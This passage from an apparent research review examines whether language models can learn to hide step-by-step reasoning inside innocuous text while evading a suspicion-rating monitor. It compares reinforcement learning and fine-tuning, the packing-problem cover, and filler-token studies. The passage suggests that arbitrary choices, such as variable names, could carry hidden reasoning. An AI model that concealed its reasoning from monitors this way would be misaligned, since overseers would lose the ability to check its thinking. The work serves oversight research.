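$$\frac{1+1+3\times 0.5}{5} = 70\%$$

which is almost exactly what the researchers measured. The average therefore makes the hidden reasoning look better than it was. A model that guesses three values out of five gets the whole sequence right only about one time in eight.

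This reward gave credit for each value separately, so the model could earn some reward without getting a whole chain right. But each step still has a small version of the parity problem. The correct third value depends on the second value and the third instruction together, and if the instructions are random, neither one alone predicts it. A model therefore earns nothing extra by starting to read its earlier marks unless it also combines them with the instructions.

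The same model combined them easily in encoded reasoning, where it had no ordinary question to answer. Roger's chicken-and-egg argument can't explain the failure, because the prompt had already given the model the convention.

### Could the model not find the method, or not carry it out?

To separate these possibilities, Schulz and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning to train six models, with between 30 billion and 975 billion parameters, on answers in which a program had already hidden the correct values. One task was a running sum with nine inputs, where the model recorded the remainder after division by three. The other was the shell game, which used a different hiding scheme. The table gives the number of updates each model needed to record 95 per cent of the values correctly, which was never more than 200 for encoded reasoning.

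| Model | Sum: messaging | Sum: steganographic reasoning | Shell game: messaging | Shell game: steganographic reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 500 | 10,200 | 700 | Not by 1,400 |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 700 | 6,800 | 500 | 2,300 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 1,000 | Not by 10,000 | 800 | 1,900 |
| Inkling-Small | 1,100 | 3,000 | 300 | 900 |
| Lightning-30B | 2,100 | Not by 21,000 | 1,900 | Not by 19,000 |
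| Inkling | 1,000 | Not by 2,000 | Not tested | Not tested |

Where models learned steganographic reasoning, it took 2.4 to 20 times as many updates as messaging. Two of the five failures are weak evidence because the researchers stopped those runs (Inkling, and Qwen on the shell game) after twice as many updates as messaging had needed, and every successful run needed more than that. Inkling's run was therefore too short to support their suggestion that its failure shows the same pattern at a larger scale. The other three failures are stronger evidence because those runs lasted about ten times as long as messaging had taken.

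It is also hard to predict which combinations will work. gpt-oss-120B failed on the running sum but learned the shell game faster, relative to messaging, than any other model, even though the shell game should be harder to compute silently. The hiding scheme may have mattered more than the computation. *StegoBench*, a benchmark of 18 schemes for hiding information in text, reports that fine-tuning succeeds when encoding consists of choices about individual tokens.

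The Qwen model that got stuck under reinforcement learning did eventually learn the nine-step sum from examples, so its size and design don't rule out steganographic reasoning. Learning it took 10,200 updates with 16 examples each, or about 163,000 examples. A few should have been enough if the model already had the skill and had merely never tried it, so fine-tuning must have built much of the skill itself.

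It is therefore hard to tell in this case whether the model could not do the task or training failed to find a way to do it. Reinforcement learning could not have solved the problem by stumbling on one good answer and repeating it, because the model first had to go through a long series of internal changes. The reinforcement-learning run may also have been too short. It included about 50,000 attempts, whereas fine-tuning used nearly 69,000 correct examples before the model completed its first hidden sequence. The comparison is rough because the fine-tuning task was longer, but it weakens the case that the 69 per cent plateau is a permanent limit.

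### How sudden was the jump?

The Qwen run on the running sum also showed an apparent breakthrough. The share of sequences with all nine values right was zero until update 4,300 and stayed below 10 per cent until about update 9,500. It then passed 90 per cent within roughly 900 updates. Meanwhile, the share of individual values that were right had been rising slowly.

Counting only fully correct sequences exaggerates a jump like this. If each value is right with probability $p$ and errors are independent, the model gets all nine right with probability $p^9$.

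| Update | Individual values correct | Complete sequences expected |
|---|---|---|
| 9,900 | 90% | 39% |
| 10,200 | 95% | 63% |
| 10,800 | 99% | 91% |

If the model got each value right 50 per cent of the time, well above the 33 per cent expected from guessing, it would still get only one whole sequence in 512 right. The model could therefore have been improving steadily during the long stretch at zero. Schulz and colleagues used only 40 test prompts for each evaluation, so a single score of zero is consistent with a true rate of up to about 7 per cent. But there were about forty zeros in a row, which suggests that the true rate was much lower for most of that time.

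The measure explains only part of the jump. If errors were independent, getting 10 per cent of complete sequences right at update 9,500 would mean getting about 77 per cent of individual values right. Accuracy on individual values would then have risen 44 points from chance in the first 9,500 updates and another 13 in the next 400. So learning did speed up near the end, but less sharply than the rate for complete sequences suggests.

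Complete sequences also reached 90 per cent a little earlier than the calculation predicts. This may be because errors cluster, since a mistake in a running sum can make every later value wrong. With 40 prompts per evaluation, the difference could also be partly due to chance.

Someone who checked only for complete successes would have had little warning, as in the research on hidden progress in parity learning. But here too the model learned from correct answers rather than rewards.

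### A cover full of arbitrary choices

The exception was the packing problem, where the model can hide values in its random selections of items. On a hidden computation with nine steps, the same Qwen model that had failed with ordinary questions went from chance to recording every value correctly in about 20 reinforcement learning updates. The suspicion rating fell from 3.3 to 1.2.

GPT-5.5 could do this without any training. Given instructions and eight examples, it recorded all 24 steps of a hidden computation almost perfectly and gave the right final answer 92 per cent of the time. Without written working it scored 46 per cent, no better than guessing. The other eight models that Schulz and colleagues tested all dropped to chance before the end. After only 50 fine-tuning updates, a 397-billion-parameter Qwen model recorded 99 per cent of values correctly.

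The likely reason is that the packing problem doesn't determine whether a given selection should include a given item, so the model can use that choice for the hidden computation without making the answer worse. In an ordinary answer, the model has to decide what to say next while also working out the next hidden value.

The comparison between the two reinforcement-learning tasks is imperfect because their penalties differed. The highest suspicion rating removed half the credit for correct values in the packing problem, but 90 per cent in the runs with ordinary questions. The messaging run still succeeded easily under the heavier penalty, so the mismatch probably explains little of the difference in results.

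Schulz and colleagues warn that the work of AI agents contains many arbitrary choices, such as what to call the variables in a program. To hide reasoning in these choices, a model would need a separate one for every hidden step, in the right order, as it had in the packing exercise. Still, a good place for a monitor to start looking for hidden reasoning is where the text could easily have been different.

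### Rewarding only the final answer

The successful packing run rewarded the model for every hidden value, which no ordinary training process would do. The researchers therefore repeated it with a reward for the final hidden answer alone, still reduced if the text looked suspicious. The 35-billion-parameter model stayed near chance, averaging 54 per cent. The 397-billion-parameter model reached 100 per cent by update 30 and also learned to record all the intermediate values, though it was not directly rewarded for them.

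Of these experiments, this one comes closest to showing steganographic reasoning that emerges because it helps with a task. But the prompt still described the code, so the larger model adopted that code instead of inventing one. Its text was also not covert by the researchers' own standard. The suspicion rating averaged 5.2 over the run and was still around 4 at the end, although it was falling when training stopped.

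The difference between the two models may come from what they could do at the start. Suppose a model carries out each of the nine steps correctly with probability $q$, and each mistake reverses the result. The final answer is then right with probability

$$\frac{1}{2}+\frac{(2q-1)^9}{2}$$

At $q = 0.75$, the final answer is right 50.1 per cent of the time. Telling that apart from guessing would take roughly 260,000 attempts, but the runs contained only about 2,560. At $q = 0.9$, the final answer is right 57 per cent of the time, which a few dozen attempts can begin to detect. A moderate advantage in each step can therefore determine whether the reward contains any usable information.

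The prompting experiments suggest that the larger model had such an advantage. Before any training, it could record hidden values in the packing problem more accurately than chance until about the twelfth step, while most of the other models dropped to chance within the first few. Those prompts included more worked examples than the training prompts, so the model may have been less accurate when reinforcement learning began. Even so, training probably strengthened an ability it already partly had. The smaller model's failure over 40 updates is weak evidence about what it could learn in a longer run.

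### When the model designs the code

In another set of runs, the 35-billion-parameter model had to propose its own hiding scheme and use it to record ten steps of a coin-style computation. A fresh copy of the model received the description of the scheme and tried to read the values back. Encoded reasoning reached 98 per cent accuracy within 100 updates, and messaging reached 99 per cent within 140. Steganographic reasoning reached between 54 and 59 per cent by update 100 and stayed in that range until the last evaluation at update 280.

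A model that records one value and guesses the other nine would score 55 per cent, and one that records two and guesses the rest would score 60. These results therefore look much like the earlier plateau, even though the model could use whatever scheme suited it.

Schulz and colleagues say this guards against the possibility that their own schemes were unusually difficult, but it only partly does. Training can favour a better design only if that design gets more reward than the others, and if every design fails after the second step, the rewards are nearly the same. A scheme that would work well after thousands of updates might at first get no more reward than one that would never work.

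The success with encoded reasoning extends the experiments with supplied codes, since the model invented a notation and used it. But the model first described the notation in plain language, which a monitored model might not be able to do.

### Did the models read their own marks?

Even the successful models might have computed every value silently and written the record afterwards. Schulz and colleagues checked this by changing one value in a model's record and letting the model continue. Suppose the correct running values begin 1, 0, 2, and the researchers change the 0 to a 1. A model that reads its own record should carry the mistake forward, while one that computes silently should return to the correct values.

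In the two successful reinforcement-learning runs on the packing problem, 84 and 71 per cent of the later values followed the mistake. In the Qwen model fine-tuned on the running sum, only 2.5 per cent of later values followed a mistake in the first value, but 45 per cent followed one in the fourth value and 80 to 95 per cent followed one after that.

This suggests that the model can silently recompute about three or four steps and relies on its record beyond that. This fits well with the failed runs, which got only the first few values right. Those models seem to have reached the limit of what they could compute silently and then had nothing to continue from.

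Other models gave messier results. After a change to its running sum, Nemotron-3-Super returned to the correct values 43 per cent of the time and followed the mistake only 28 per cent of the time. Averages like these give more weight to early changes, because more values follow them, and early in the sequence is where models can recompute. In the shell game, the models followed later mistakes more often, reaching 65 to 80 per cent for the last positions, but many values matched neither the correct sequence nor the altered one.

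The researchers call this good but inconclusive evidence that the successful models reasoned through their hidden text. Changing a value puts the model in a situation it didn't encounter in training. The test shows which source the model relies on when its record and its silent computation disagree, but the model might use both when they agree.

### Too much for one forward pass?

Schulz and colleagues suspect that steganographic reasoning is hard because a model has to do so much in a single forward pass. It must read the previous value, work out the next one and hide it while continuing an ordinary sentence. Sending a hidden message involves no such calculation, and encoded reasoning doesn't have to look like ordinary text. Karpov similarly says his hidden counting task requires the model to decode, calculate and encode at each step.

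This would explain why models that have both component skills still fail to combine them, and why the packing problem is so much easier. But some schemes in the prompting experiments recorded only one value per sentence, and the models still failed, even though they could have used the forward passes for the many words in between to prepare. They also failed at Karpov's acrostics, which used the first letter of each sentence.

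Prompting is the weakest of the three methods, so these failures don't refute the hypothesis. A direct test would fine-tune one model to hide a value in every word and another to hide one in every tenth word, with the same computation. If crowding within a forward pass is the main obstacle, the second model should learn much faster. If it doesn't, the harder part may be learning to treat earlier formatting as information and use it at the right time.

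The researchers describe their results as an upper bound on what models can currently learn, because they explained the behaviour to the models and used simple computations and frequent rewards. They acknowledge that this bound could be too low. There may be an easy scheme for ordinary text that they did not think of, and they prompted the most capable models but did not train them. They report only one reinforcement-learning run for each condition, with 64 attempts per update. Within each group of models tested, only the more capable ones succeeded, so a much larger run on a leading model could give a different result.

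### A warning from rows of dots

Research on silent computation gives a reason not to rely too heavily on failures in small models. In *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) trained a transformer with 34 million parameters to decide whether any three entries in a list added up to zero, with each digit added separately and tens dropped. With 12 entries, the model scored 66 per cent when it answered immediately and 100 per cent when it first produced a long row of dots. The dots contained no information, but they gave the network more places to check pairs of entries in parallel.

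The model learned to use the dots only when half its training examples included written-out sums of pairs that could be calculated independently of one another. When Pfau and colleagues trained it on 14-entry lists with only dots and final answers, its accuracy stayed at about 71 per cent in all three runs, no better than that of a model without dots. Examples with ordinary step-by-step working, where later steps depend on earlier ones, did not help either. As with steganographic reasoning, the network could use this skill but had great difficulty learning it.

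Commercial models gained nothing from such filler at the time, but some now benefit from it. Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) found in *Reading Between the Dots* that adding filler raised the accuracy of DeepSeek V3 from 31 to 61 per cent on small systems of equations, and that of Kimi K2 from 18 to 36 per cent. Neither model had been specially trained to use it. A later version, Kimi K2.5, also improved when it wrote the filler itself, with accuracy rising from 29 to 46 per cent when the filler was a row of numbers.

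So a skill that a small network needed carefully chosen examples to learn appeared in much larger networks as a by-product of ordinary training. Steganographic reasoning could emerge the same way, although it is harder because the text has to record the right values and also answer another question.

Filler can't fully replace a written code either. Brauer and colleagues looked inside DeepSeek V3 and found that the intermediate results appeared across the layers in the same order as when the model answered immediately, but spread over more positions. The dots gave the network more positions to compute in but no more layers, so a long shell game would still require writing out intermediate steps.
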